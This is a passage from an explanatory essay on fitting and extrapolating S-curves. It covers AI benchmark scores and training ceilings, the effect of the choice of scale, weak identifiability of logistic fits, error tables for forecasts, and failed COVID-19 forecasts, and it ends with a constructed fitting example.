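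Many other changes altered the speed of learning but left the ceiling about the same. When Khatri and colleagues removed individual improvements from their final recipe, most ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin of error. In that recipe, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger Scout model. The effect of a change on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so a developer cannot add up the gains from separate experiments.

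The ceiling also depends on the task. In a run that combined mathematics and code, the fitted ceilings were 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code, and the curve for code was much less steep. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved other mathematics scores but barely improved coding, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Training their models on the same problems up to 25 times did little harm, but at 100 repetitions the models began to overfit, meaning they adapted too closely to those problems.

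A model's score on the same problems also depends on how many attempts it gets. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved 73.0% of the problems in the benchmark MATH500 on a typical single attempt and 97.8% at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics, the single-attempt score rose to 87.1%, while the score for 1,024 attempts fell to 96.6%. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both scores rose. In Shen and colleagues' larger chess models, the single-attempt score kept rising but the score for 16 attempts stayed nearly flat. A curve of single-attempt scores can therefore show that a model is becoming more reliable without showing that it can solve a wider range of problems.

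Pre-training affects both a model's performance at the start of reinforcement learning and its later improvement. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster. Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough data for a reliable sigmoid fit, and their fitted ceilings were higher when pre-training loss was lower. Shen and colleagues also found that pre-training had a similar effect on performance and speed of improvement in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

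When a training curve flattens, developers can therefore return to pre-training and start reinforcement learning again from a better model. Each new run may level off, but its ceiling can be higher than the last one's. Manufacturers of phthalic anhydride similarly passed the limit of one raw material by switching to another. Progress across generations of models depends on how often developers can make such improvements and how much each one costs, neither of which can be read from a single training curve.

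## How the choice of scale creates or removes a bend

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so if a model keeps improving, the curve of its pass rate must eventually bend. The same improvement might form a straight line in other units, so whether the curve has an inflection point depends on the units used.

Suppose the diameter of the largest telescope mirrors follows a logistic curve. The diameter grows fastest at half its ceiling. A mirror's area determines how much light the telescope collects. The area is proportional to the square of the diameter, so it grows fastest later, when the diameter is at two-thirds of its ceiling. When the diameter is at 60% of its ceiling, its growth is already slowing while the growth in area is still speeding up.

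If z = f(y) is the new scale, then z'' = f'(y)y'' + f''(y)(y')². At the inflection point of y, y'' is zero, but the second term is zero only if f''(y) is also zero. Converting metres to feet is linear, so it leaves the inflection point where it was. Squaring y or taking its logarithm moves the point, and some conversions remove it or create one where the original graph was a straight line.

### One series in three units

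The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, the same ratio that Fisher and Pry used for market shares. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a score of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. The table shows one series of yearly test scores in three units.

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score in per cent | Log-odds |
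|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 1.56 | -3 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 2.48 | -2 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 3.29 | -1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 3.91 | 0 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 4.29 | 1 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 4.48 | 2 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 4.56 | 3 |

The score rises by 7 points in the first year, by 23 in the third and fourth, and by 7 again in the last, so its curve has an inflection point at year 3. The logarithm of the score rises by less every year, so its curve has no inflection point. The log-odds rise by exactly 1 a year, which makes a straight line. The share of wrong answers falls by 8% in the first year and by 60% in the last, so someone who cares about errors could say that progress sped up throughout. The data alone give no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

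### Why percentage scores level off

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes test scores with the formula score = σ(α(C - D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score rises, and σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(-x)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score are α(C - D), so if ability rises steadily, the log-odds form a straight line and the score follows a logistic curve. The table above shows this for an example with α = 1 and ability rising by one unit a year.

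The curve's shape depends on the mix of problems, as it did for the child's test scores. If most problems are moderately difficult, a steadily improving model solves a few more each year at first, then many more, then only a few more again. A wider spread of difficulty covers a larger range of ability. But *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that it also leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier. The test's designer therefore partly decides how long the S-curve takes.

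Near the top, the score is a poor measure of how fast ability is rising. If ability rises by one unit as usual in year 7 of the example, the score goes from 95.3% to 98.2%. If ability instead rises by five units, the score goes to 99.97%. On a test with 50 problems, these two results differ by about one problem. AI researchers call such a test saturated. A test can also saturate below 100% if some of its official answers are wrong.

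Scores near zero are just as hard to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, warns that a straight line through the scores of systems that still do very poorly could suggest that success is decades or even centuries away. On the OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a mathematics competition for strong school students, GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 7% in April 2024, according to the data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A straight line through those two scores would have reached 77% more than 12 years after April 2024, and a straight line in log-odds would have reached it after about two years. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 77% in less than ten months.

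### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best AI score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In May 2026 it was about 48%. In date order, the three scores are about -2.9, -0.1 and 3.7 in log-odds.

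| Measure of progress | July 2025 to May 2026 | May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per month | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Doubling time of the score | 3.1 months | 3.9 months |
| Rise in log-odds per month | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The log-odds rose more than three times as fast in the second period, even though the score was nearing its maximum. On a log plot of the score, the same progress slowed down. A forecaster who saw only that the score was near its maximum could have concluded that AI's progress in mathematics was ending, although by two of these three measures it had just sped up.

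The acceleration is less certain than it looks in the table, because the problem set changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update fixing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors could have kept models from reaching 100% on the old set. If the highest possible score had been 60%, the May result would have been 80% of the maximum, and the log-odds would have risen only about 1.5 times as fast in the second period. With a maximum of 55%, the acceleration would almost disappear. Not every error makes a problem impossible to get right, so the real maximum may have been higher.

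The last value is also imprecise. A score of 97.6% on 43 problems means one wrong answer. With two wrong answers the log-odds would be 3.0, and with none they would be infinite.

Log-odds also cannot show why a model solved more problems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* considers a model that suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. Telling these apart requires looking at the problems.

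### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track AI progress for long, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests. If a weak and a medium model both take an easy test, and the medium model and a strong one both take a hard test, the medium model's results link the two tests. The ECI can then compare the weak and strong models even though they have no test in common.

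Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They used the formula above to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. They did not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not force ability to rise in a straight line over time.

The scores do not determine the zero point or the unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and because its zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

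The three mathematics tests in the table cover different parts of the scale. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the FrontierMath scores are for Tiers 1 to 3. A dash means Epoch AI's data have no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
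| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K but could solve almost none of the problems on the OTIS test. Scores on each test follow their own S-curve, while the index keeps rising as models progress from one test to the next.

The effect of an ECI point varies by test. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 90 on the OTIS test and roughly 30 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This claim depends on the logistic formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to one from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the rise from 50% to 73% counts more than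 three times as much as the other. The straight line explained 87% of the variation in scores, and the logistic explained 86%.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says that swapping one formula for another would change mainly the details, but treats changes in the tests themselves as a bigger problem. On average, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models are trained for. If one formula does not suit old and new tests equally well, steady progress could appear to speed up where the two sets of tests join. The essay suggests this may partly explain the acceleration around 2024 that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in three of four measures, but calls its own evidence far from conclusive.

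### From the index to usefulness

Even if the ECI measured ability perfectly, a straight line on it would not show how fast AI was becoming more useful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. On that basis, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean the time horizon grew eightfold every year. The y-axis essay describes the straight ECI line and the steep time-horizon curve as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

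Neither axis is obviously the right one. The essay gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, this upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. According to the essay, that is implausible, and the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in the time horizon could reflect steady growth in ability. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so the hours themselves may be the right measure for some purposes.

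The value of a higher success rate also depends on the job. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors. A research system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could already be extremely valuable. If both systems' success rates followed the same S-curve, usefulness would rise suddenly in each case, but late for the autopilot and early for the research system.

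### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers had a similar dispute about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not be enough to predict such an ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of metric produces these jumps. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems absent and then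 appears quickly, although the model was improving all along. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems with other metrics, the sequence of digits became increasingly correct as models got larger, and the jump disappeared.

Later work found jumps that this argument does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. It used the share of correct answers and two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. All three improved markedly once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. If the probabilities really were flat before that point, no change of vertical scale would remove the bend, because rescaling can make a rise steeper or shallower but cannot make a flat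 line rise.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even when measured continuously, by the loss on the token each model predicted worst. An average over many such models could rise smoothly while individual models jumped, as happened with the animals whose learning curves Gallistel and colleagues examined.

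A jump that comes from the metric can still matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that people often care about the metric that jumps, such as whether a program passes its tests, and may not be able to predict it from a smoother one. Researchers may also identify the smooth metric only after seeing the jump. In the ten-token example, someone who needs the whole answer to be right gets little value until p is high, even if p has been rising steadily.

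*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms. The 2023 claim is therefore a good reason to check a jump in other units, but not to assume that every jump will disappear.

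### Naming the quantity first

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends using most test scores only to rank models and record milestones. It recommends reading slopes and bends only from quantities with natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI or how much profit an AI agent makes. The y-axis essay similarly advises arguing about specific quantities, such as the number of incidents or the price of insurance for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, although they also depend on competition and on how quickly companies change the way they work.

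These quantities can have different ceilings, or none, so a forecaster has to specify a quantity before asking whether it is in the upper half of an S-curve. AI can solve at most 43 problems in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. The time that AI can save mathematicians may have a ceiling too, but the test scores do not show where it is.

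## What early data reveal about the midpoint and the ceiling

After choosing a quantity and its units, forecasters still need to estimate its midpoint and ceiling. Many do this by fitting a logistic curve to the rise so far. Early in the rise, however, growth has slowed so little that ordinary measurement error can hide the slowdown.

### The gap between a logistic and its early exponential

Early on, a logistic curve follows the exponential E = L exp(k(t - t0)). Dividing the logistic formula by E gives y/E = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t - t0))), which equals 1 - y/L. The logistic therefore lies below this exponential by exactly the fraction y/L. The gap is 1% when the level is 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10% and 50% at the midpoint.

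In practice the gap looks smaller, because the forecaster has to estimate k from the same data. Suppose the forecaster takes exact measurements at equal intervals while a logistic rises from 1% to 10% of its ceiling. The best-fitting exponential accounts for most of the slowdown with a growth rate about 4% below k, so it stays within about 2% of the logistic throughout.

Few records are accurate enough to show a bend of 2%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, uses an error of 10% per measurement as an example. With independent errors of that size, it would take about 700 measurements for the bend to stand out by two standard errors. With errors of 2%, it would take about 30. Modis also reports that when he updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the figures he had originally used had changed by up to 80%.

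The kind of error also matters. Sandberg and colleagues note that an error of fixed size usually does more harm than a percentage error. Early levels are small, so a fixed error is large relative to them. Rare but very large errors are worse. If errors follow a bell curve, about 30 observations are enough to stabilise an average, but with one heavy-tailed distribution the same precision takes 100 billion.

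### Three exact measurements

A model is identifiable if the available data can in principle determine its parameters. The logistic model is identifiable because three exact measurements, however early, determine its three parameters and therefore the whole curve.

The calculation is short if the measurements are equally spaced. On a logistic, the difference between 1/y and 1/L shrinks by the same factor at every step. If z is 1/y, three successive measurements give 1/L = (z1 z3 - z2²) / (z1 + z3 - 2 z2). For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 that at first doubles about once a year could have levels of 1.000, 1.980 and 3.883 in three successive years. The formula recovers the ceiling of 100 from these levels, although the last is less than 4% of it.

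If the third measurement is 1% too low, the estimated ceiling falls to 49. If it is 1% too high, the three values grow slightly faster than an exponential, and no logistic fits them. Even rounding the values to two decimal places changes the estimate to 93.

Early data determine the growth rate k and the height of the early exponential, L exp(-k t0). But, as with AI training curves, they hardly distinguish a high ceiling with a late midpoint from a low ceiling with an early one. Sandberg and colleagues call this weak identifiability. When they plotted the fitting error for every combination of ceiling and midpoint, a vast range of combinations fitted about equally well at first. With more data, this range narrowed to a long trench, and only later to a single best point.

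They also cite work by Aidan Daly and colleagues on how strongly each parameter affects a sigmoid at different times. Before the inflection point, changing the growth rate alters the curve, but changing the ceiling hardly affects it. Afterwards the reverse is true. A long record of early measurements therefore cannot replace a few late ones.

### Sigmoids that no early data can separate

The three-measurement calculation also assumes that the curve is a logistic. Without that assumption, even perfect early data may not be enough, as Sandberg and colleagues showed with sigmoids that share a lower half. In another family of their curves, the damping function H equals 1 until the level reaches the midpoint, L/2, and then falls linearly to zero at L. Growth is exactly exponential up to L/2, where it is fastest, and then slows.

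In one model, four growth curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the level reaches 0.25, when the one with the lowest ceiling starts to bend. Before then, nobody could determine a curve's ceiling or midpoint from the data, because the damping has not begun.

This could happen in a real epidemic if the disease spreads first through one group and then another. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two contagions in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In the first, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and people become infectious a day after catching the disease. In the second, only 10% of the small group is immune and nobody in the large group is, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious.

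Only 25% of people in the first population can ever catch the disease, compared with 99% in the second, yet the two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days before they diverge sharply. A logistic curve fitted to those 18 days would give a definite ceiling in both cases, but that ceiling would come from the choice of formula. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

### Simulated forecasts

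To test a more favourable case, Sandberg and colleagues generated data from a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint at time 0. They took five measurements, at times -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first three true values were smaller than this standard deviation. By the last measurement, the curve had reached 27% of its ceiling.

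They estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The starting ranges were 0 to 4 for the growth rate, 0 to 2 for the ceiling and -4 to 4 for the midpoint, with all values in each range equally likely. They repeated the process, including the measurements, 500 times.

| What the forecaster knows | Average estimate of the ceiling | Standard deviation |
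|---|---|---|
| Growth rate unknown | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Growth rate known | 1.04 | 0.19 |

Knowing the growth rate brought the average estimate much closer to the true ceiling. But averaging 500 trials cancels most of the random error, while a real forecaster has only one history. If the standard deviations describe the spread between trials, the typical error of a single estimate is about 0.18 with an unknown growth rate and 0.19 with a known one. Knowing the growth rate would then correct the tendency to guess too low without making an individual forecast more accurate.

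The starting range also helped, because it was centred on the true ceiling and ruled out anything above 2. A forecaster with no data would have estimated the ceiling at exactly 1.

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook ran a similar simulation without such a range. He took 16 measurements of the same logistic at random times and added errors of the same size. His software failed to find a fit with data up to time -2, when the curve is at 12% of its ceiling, and again with data up to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

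Taking more measurements over the same period narrowed the estimates when the software could produce them, but did not help when it had failed to. A commenter on Cook's page applied a Bayesian method to 10,000 measurements from the earliest period and estimated the growth rate at between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the midpoint were still poorly determined.

### A midpoint now and a ceiling at twice the current level

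Failed sigmoid forecasts tend to err in two ways. The first is to place the midpoint close to the present. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived around day 20. A forecaster who refitted the curve every day would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow.

The second error follows from the first, because a logistic curve with its midpoint near the present has a ceiling of about twice the current level. Modis observes that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data strengthen this bias. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent data more weight.

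If nothing else is known about the ceiling, twice the current level is not an absurd guess for it. Suppose the chance that the ceiling is more than m times the current level is 1/m. The median is then twice the current level, but there is a 10% chance that the ceiling is over ten times the current level and a 1% chance that it is over a hundred times. Sandberg and colleagues add that a sigmoid spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so the halfway level is the one an observer is least likely to see.

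Doubling the current level while growth is still speeding up can underestimate or overestimate the ceiling, depending on the damping. A logistic curve is below half its ceiling before its inflection point, so doubling the level gives a lower bound. The same is true of the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point comes even earlier. But the Richards curve with c = 4 has its inflection point at 67% of the ceiling. At 60%, its growth is still speeding up, and doubling the level would overestimate the ceiling by 20%.

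Sandberg and colleagues state the rule differently. They treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping grows linearly or faster with the level, and as an upper bound if damping grows quickly as soon as the level rises above zero. The upper bound fails for the doubling rule on a Gompertz curve, where damping is strong from the start but doubling the level still gives too low a ceiling. The position of the inflection point is a safer guide if the forecaster has some reason to expect it at a particular fraction of the ceiling.

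For the midpoint, the bias provides less help. An estimate near the present may mean only that the midpoint has not happened yet.

### Errors in height and errors in date

Large errors in the ceiling can correspond to small errors in the date of the midpoint. On a logistic, the time left until the midpoint is ln(L/y - 1)/k. The table gives this time in doubling times at the initial growth rate, and in calendar time for two speeds of growth.

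| Ceiling as a multiple of the current level | Doubling times until the midpoint | If doubling takes four months | If doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | now | now |
| 10 | 3.2 | 13 months | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 months | 19.9 years |

While growth is still far below the ceiling L, a tenfold error in L moves the estimated midpoint by only about 3.3 doubling times, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about ten. If doubling takes four months, two forecasters whose estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of ten could therefore differ by only about 13 months on when growth will be fastest.

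A small error in the estimated date of the midpoint produces a large error in the estimated ceiling. With a doubling time of four months, placing the midpoint one year too early makes the estimated ceiling eight times too low. A forecast of when growth will slow can therefore be useful even if the forecast of the ceiling is almost worthless.

This holds only if growth stays close to exponential until the ceiling begins to slow it. On a curve such as t^3, whose doubling times keep lengthening, a forecaster's tenfold error in the level growth will reach causes a much larger error in the date than it would on an exponential curve.

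Sandberg and colleagues consider bias in the estimated date of the midpoint more harmful than uncertainty about the ceiling, because decisions often depend on when growth will turn. A government that expects an epidemic to peak next week may not act. The ceiling usually matters later, and its exact height is rarely decisive, although they mention herd immunity as an exception.

### Debecker and Modis's error tables

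Forecasters who publish a fitted ceiling often give no margin of error. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tried to estimate how large these margins should be. They fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 sets of simulated data with random errors. They used the results to compile tables of the expected error in each parameter, given the share of the curve that the data cover, the error in each measurement and the desired confidence level.

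By their rule of thumb, the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each measurement is accurate to within 10%. In 2007 Modis gave the same margin for data covering about half the curve, but with 95% confidence. In a subsection of the review *Forecasting* (2020), Modis cites a version of the study dated 2021, also based on 35,000 fits, and calls it unique.

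The results for early data are much worse. As Debecker and Modis (2020) recall in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, fits to the first 20% of a curve showed a trade-off between the growth rate and the ceiling. If the fitted growth rate was 10% lower, the fitted ceiling could be twice as high. An error in the growth rate that would hardly affect next year's forecast can therefore make the estimate of the ceiling badly wrong.

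In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) applied the tables to energy data ending in 2017 or early 2018. The two oil series are cumulative totals. Fracking means extracting oil from shale with high-pressure fluid.

| Series | Share of the curve covered | Error in the ceiling | Midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy consumption per year | 70% | ±14% | 1997, ±3 years | 90% |
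| US oil from standard wells | 85% | ±2.8% | June 1976, ±3 months | 95% |
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | February 2021, ±1.5 years | 95% |

As expected, the margins are wide for the youngest curve and narrow for the oldest. But to look up the margin, a forecaster needs to know what share of the curve the data cover, which depends on the ceiling the forecaster is trying to estimate. If the true ceiling for fracking is three times the fitted one, the data covered only 10% of the curve, and Modis looked up the wrong margin. Underestimating the ceiling makes the curve look more complete and therefore the forecast more reliable.

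The margins also assume that growth follows a logistic curve and will continue to. Total US oil production followed one until about 2008, when it had reached 80% of the fitted ceiling. Then fracking expanded rapidly. The 2.8% margin applies only to standard wells, because Modis separated them from fracking after that expansion. A margin calculated in 2007 for all US oil would not have allowed for fracking.

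Modis responds to such cases by arguing that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred in the period the data cover. If competitors launched powerful new products in that period, another launch is no reason to doubt the forecast, but a nuclear war would be. This is a sensible condition for using any trend. But forecasters often learn only afterwards whether an event was of a familiar kind, so they can also use the condition to excuse a failed forecast.

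In one case the error was within the range given by the tables. Modis forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later the forecast proved 18% too low. Critics published the failure, and he answered that 18% was less than the expected error at 95% confidence. That is a fair defence of the tables, but it also shows how wide their error margins are, since he had already adjusted the fit upwards to correct for the bias towards a low ceiling.

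### Epidemics that slow down without stopping

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one could forecast the peak of an epidemic before it arrived. Their reason goes beyond weak identifiability, because even a slowdown in infections does not show that a peak is coming.

In their model, people who have not caught the disease enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. In the long run, a fraction p/(p + q) of them is outside lockdown. R0 is the number of people each infected person would infect without a lockdown. If R0 multiplied by p/(p + q) is below 1, the lockdown ends the epidemic. If it is above 1, the epidemic settles into slower exponential growth. In both cases the curve bends the same way at first.

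The parameters that Castro and colleagues took from the middle of their estimates for Spain are an example of the second case. With these parameters, active cases would double every 1.7 days at first and about every 31 days under lockdown, an 18-fold slowdown. Growth would then continue at the slower rate until susceptible people became scarce. A logistic curve fitted during the slowdown would therefore have shown a false ceiling.

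Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. The model matched the past closely but gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. The 95% range of forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and a forecaster would have had to predict the government's decisions as well.

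Castro and colleagues got a wide range of possible futures even when they repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data generated by the model itself. They used only data from the growth phase. They had chosen parameters for an epidemic that the lockdown would not stop, yet the fit gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop it. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the estimated date at which active cases would fall below 1,000 still varied by about three months, around the end of October. Castro and colleagues also point out that logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so they cannot represent an epidemic that slows but does not stop. Fitting one of these curves therefore cannot show whether growth will end.

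### Failed COVID-19 forecasts

Many people fitted sigmoids to COVID-19 cases anyway. Fits to outbreaks in China worked well in retrospect. Sandberg and colleagues describe a data scientist whose curve for the United States fitted very well in April 2020 but later stopped fitting, as he reported on his blog. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October of that year, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the actual number was at least ten times as high.

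They blame some of these failures on poor government responses and on second and third waves that the models left out. Still, most of the errors were forecasts of too few cases and too early an end, which is the pattern that the low-ceiling bias would produce.

The bias can also distort conclusions about the past. Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to the first or main wave in the 25 most affected countries where, by mid-May 2020, that wave was more than 95% complete. For each country, they fitted one curve to the data up to the peak in daily cases and another to the whole wave. The whole-wave fits usually had lower growth rates and higher ceilings. They concluded that slowing the epidemic had probably increased the total number of infections.

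Their earlier work suggests another explanation. Fits to early data tend to put the ceiling too low, so the ceiling would often rise between the two fits even if the lockdowns had no effect on the total. The simulations also showed that fitting error alone can produce a link between lower growth rates and higher ceilings. Governments facing larger outbreaks may also have taken longer to control them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that flattening the curve caused more infections.

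### When an early fit is useful

Early fits are more useful if the forecaster has information from outside the data, and the most valuable is the height of the ceiling. Suppose a product has 5% of a market that it can take over completely, and the ratio of its share to its rivals' share grows at a rate of k = 0.4 a year. Its midpoint is ln(19)/0.4, or about 7.4 years, away. If the true share is 10% higher or lower than measured, the midpoint moves by about three months. An error of 5% in k moves it by four to five months.

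Even a mistaken ceiling has a limited effect on the estimated midpoint. If the product could take only 60% of the market rather than all of it, it would reach half of its final share after 6.0 years instead of 7.4, but the forecast of that final share would be wrong by 40 percentage points.

The population is an upper limit on how many people an infectious disease can infect, and R0 gives a rough estimate of a lower limit. If people mix at random, the epidemic begins to shrink once a fraction 1 - 1/R0 of the population has been infected, which is 33% for an R0 of 1.5 and 67% for an R0 of 3. Early in a new epidemic, estimates of R0 may vary as widely as between 1.5 and 3, and people do not mix at random. Evidence from similar diseases or contact patterns can improve the estimate.

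If forecasters know that the curve is symmetrical, they can also get the ceiling by doubling the level at which growth per unit of time peaked, but only once that peak has passed. Evidence for symmetry has to come from knowledge of the process. Modis similarly advises forecasters to look for something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource before they fit a logistic. He also accepts a good fit as evidence, but only if it covers a large section of the curve.

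Sandberg and colleagues discuss another rule, from an early paper on COVID-19, that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. That paper badly underestimated the ceiling, so the epidemics it studied seemed to have passed this threshold when they had not. The rule might work for a market share, whose ceiling does not depend on the fitted curve. For most measures of performance, the forecaster would first need outside evidence of a limit, such as a physical constraint. A formal comparison of several models can show which curves the data rule out, but it cannot provide information about damping that has not yet begun.

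## Statistical tests and the forecasting record

Several curves usually fit a short record of growth. Statistical tests can rule some of them out and estimate a range for the ceiling, but a poor choice of scale or error model at the start distorts every later comparison. The steps below therefore appear in the order a forecaster should take them, and all use the same small set of numbers.

### A constructed example

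The data in this example are made up. Someone measures an invention's performance once a year from year 0, when the invention is ten years old, to year 10. The measured levels are 10, 12, 18, 24, 26, 36, 53, 56, 67, 101 and 107. Each contains a random error, typically about 8%.

The forecaster first chooses a scale and an error model. A given percentage error has the same size at every level on a logarithmic scale, so here the curves should be fitted to the logarithms of the levels. In a fit to the raw levels, an 8% error in year 10 would count more than 100 times as much as an 8% error in year 0, and the last few years would almost entirely determine the fit. Raw levels would be better if the instrument were always off by about the same number of units.

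The next step is to plot the relative growth rate in three ways:

- Against the level, a straight-line fall suggests a logistic, and the line reaches zero at the ceiling.
- Against time, the inverse of the rate rises in a straight line if growth follows a power of time.
- Against effort, the plot can reveal that growth slowed only because effort did.

In the example, single years are too noisy for this because the yearly increase varies between 6% and 51%. Averaged over five years, the relative growth rate falls from 25.6% a year in the first half to 21.8% in the second. A straight line through these two rates, plotted against the typical levels of 19 and 62, reaches zero at a level of about 310. But errors of 8% would typically change the difference between the two rates by about four percentage points, as much as the slowdown itself.

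### Three curves that fit about equally well

The forecaster then fits every candidate curve by minimising the same measure of error, or loss, which here is the sum of squared errors in the logarithm of the level. If one curve were fitted to the logarithms and another to the raw levels, their scores would not be comparable.

The best fits are:

- exponential: y = 10.5 exp(0.243t)
- power of time since the invention: y = 0.0027 (t + 10)^3.53
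- logistic: y = 300 / (1 + exp(-0.283(t - 11.9)))

| | Exponential | Power of time | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters estimated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0836 | 0.0779 | 0.0657 |
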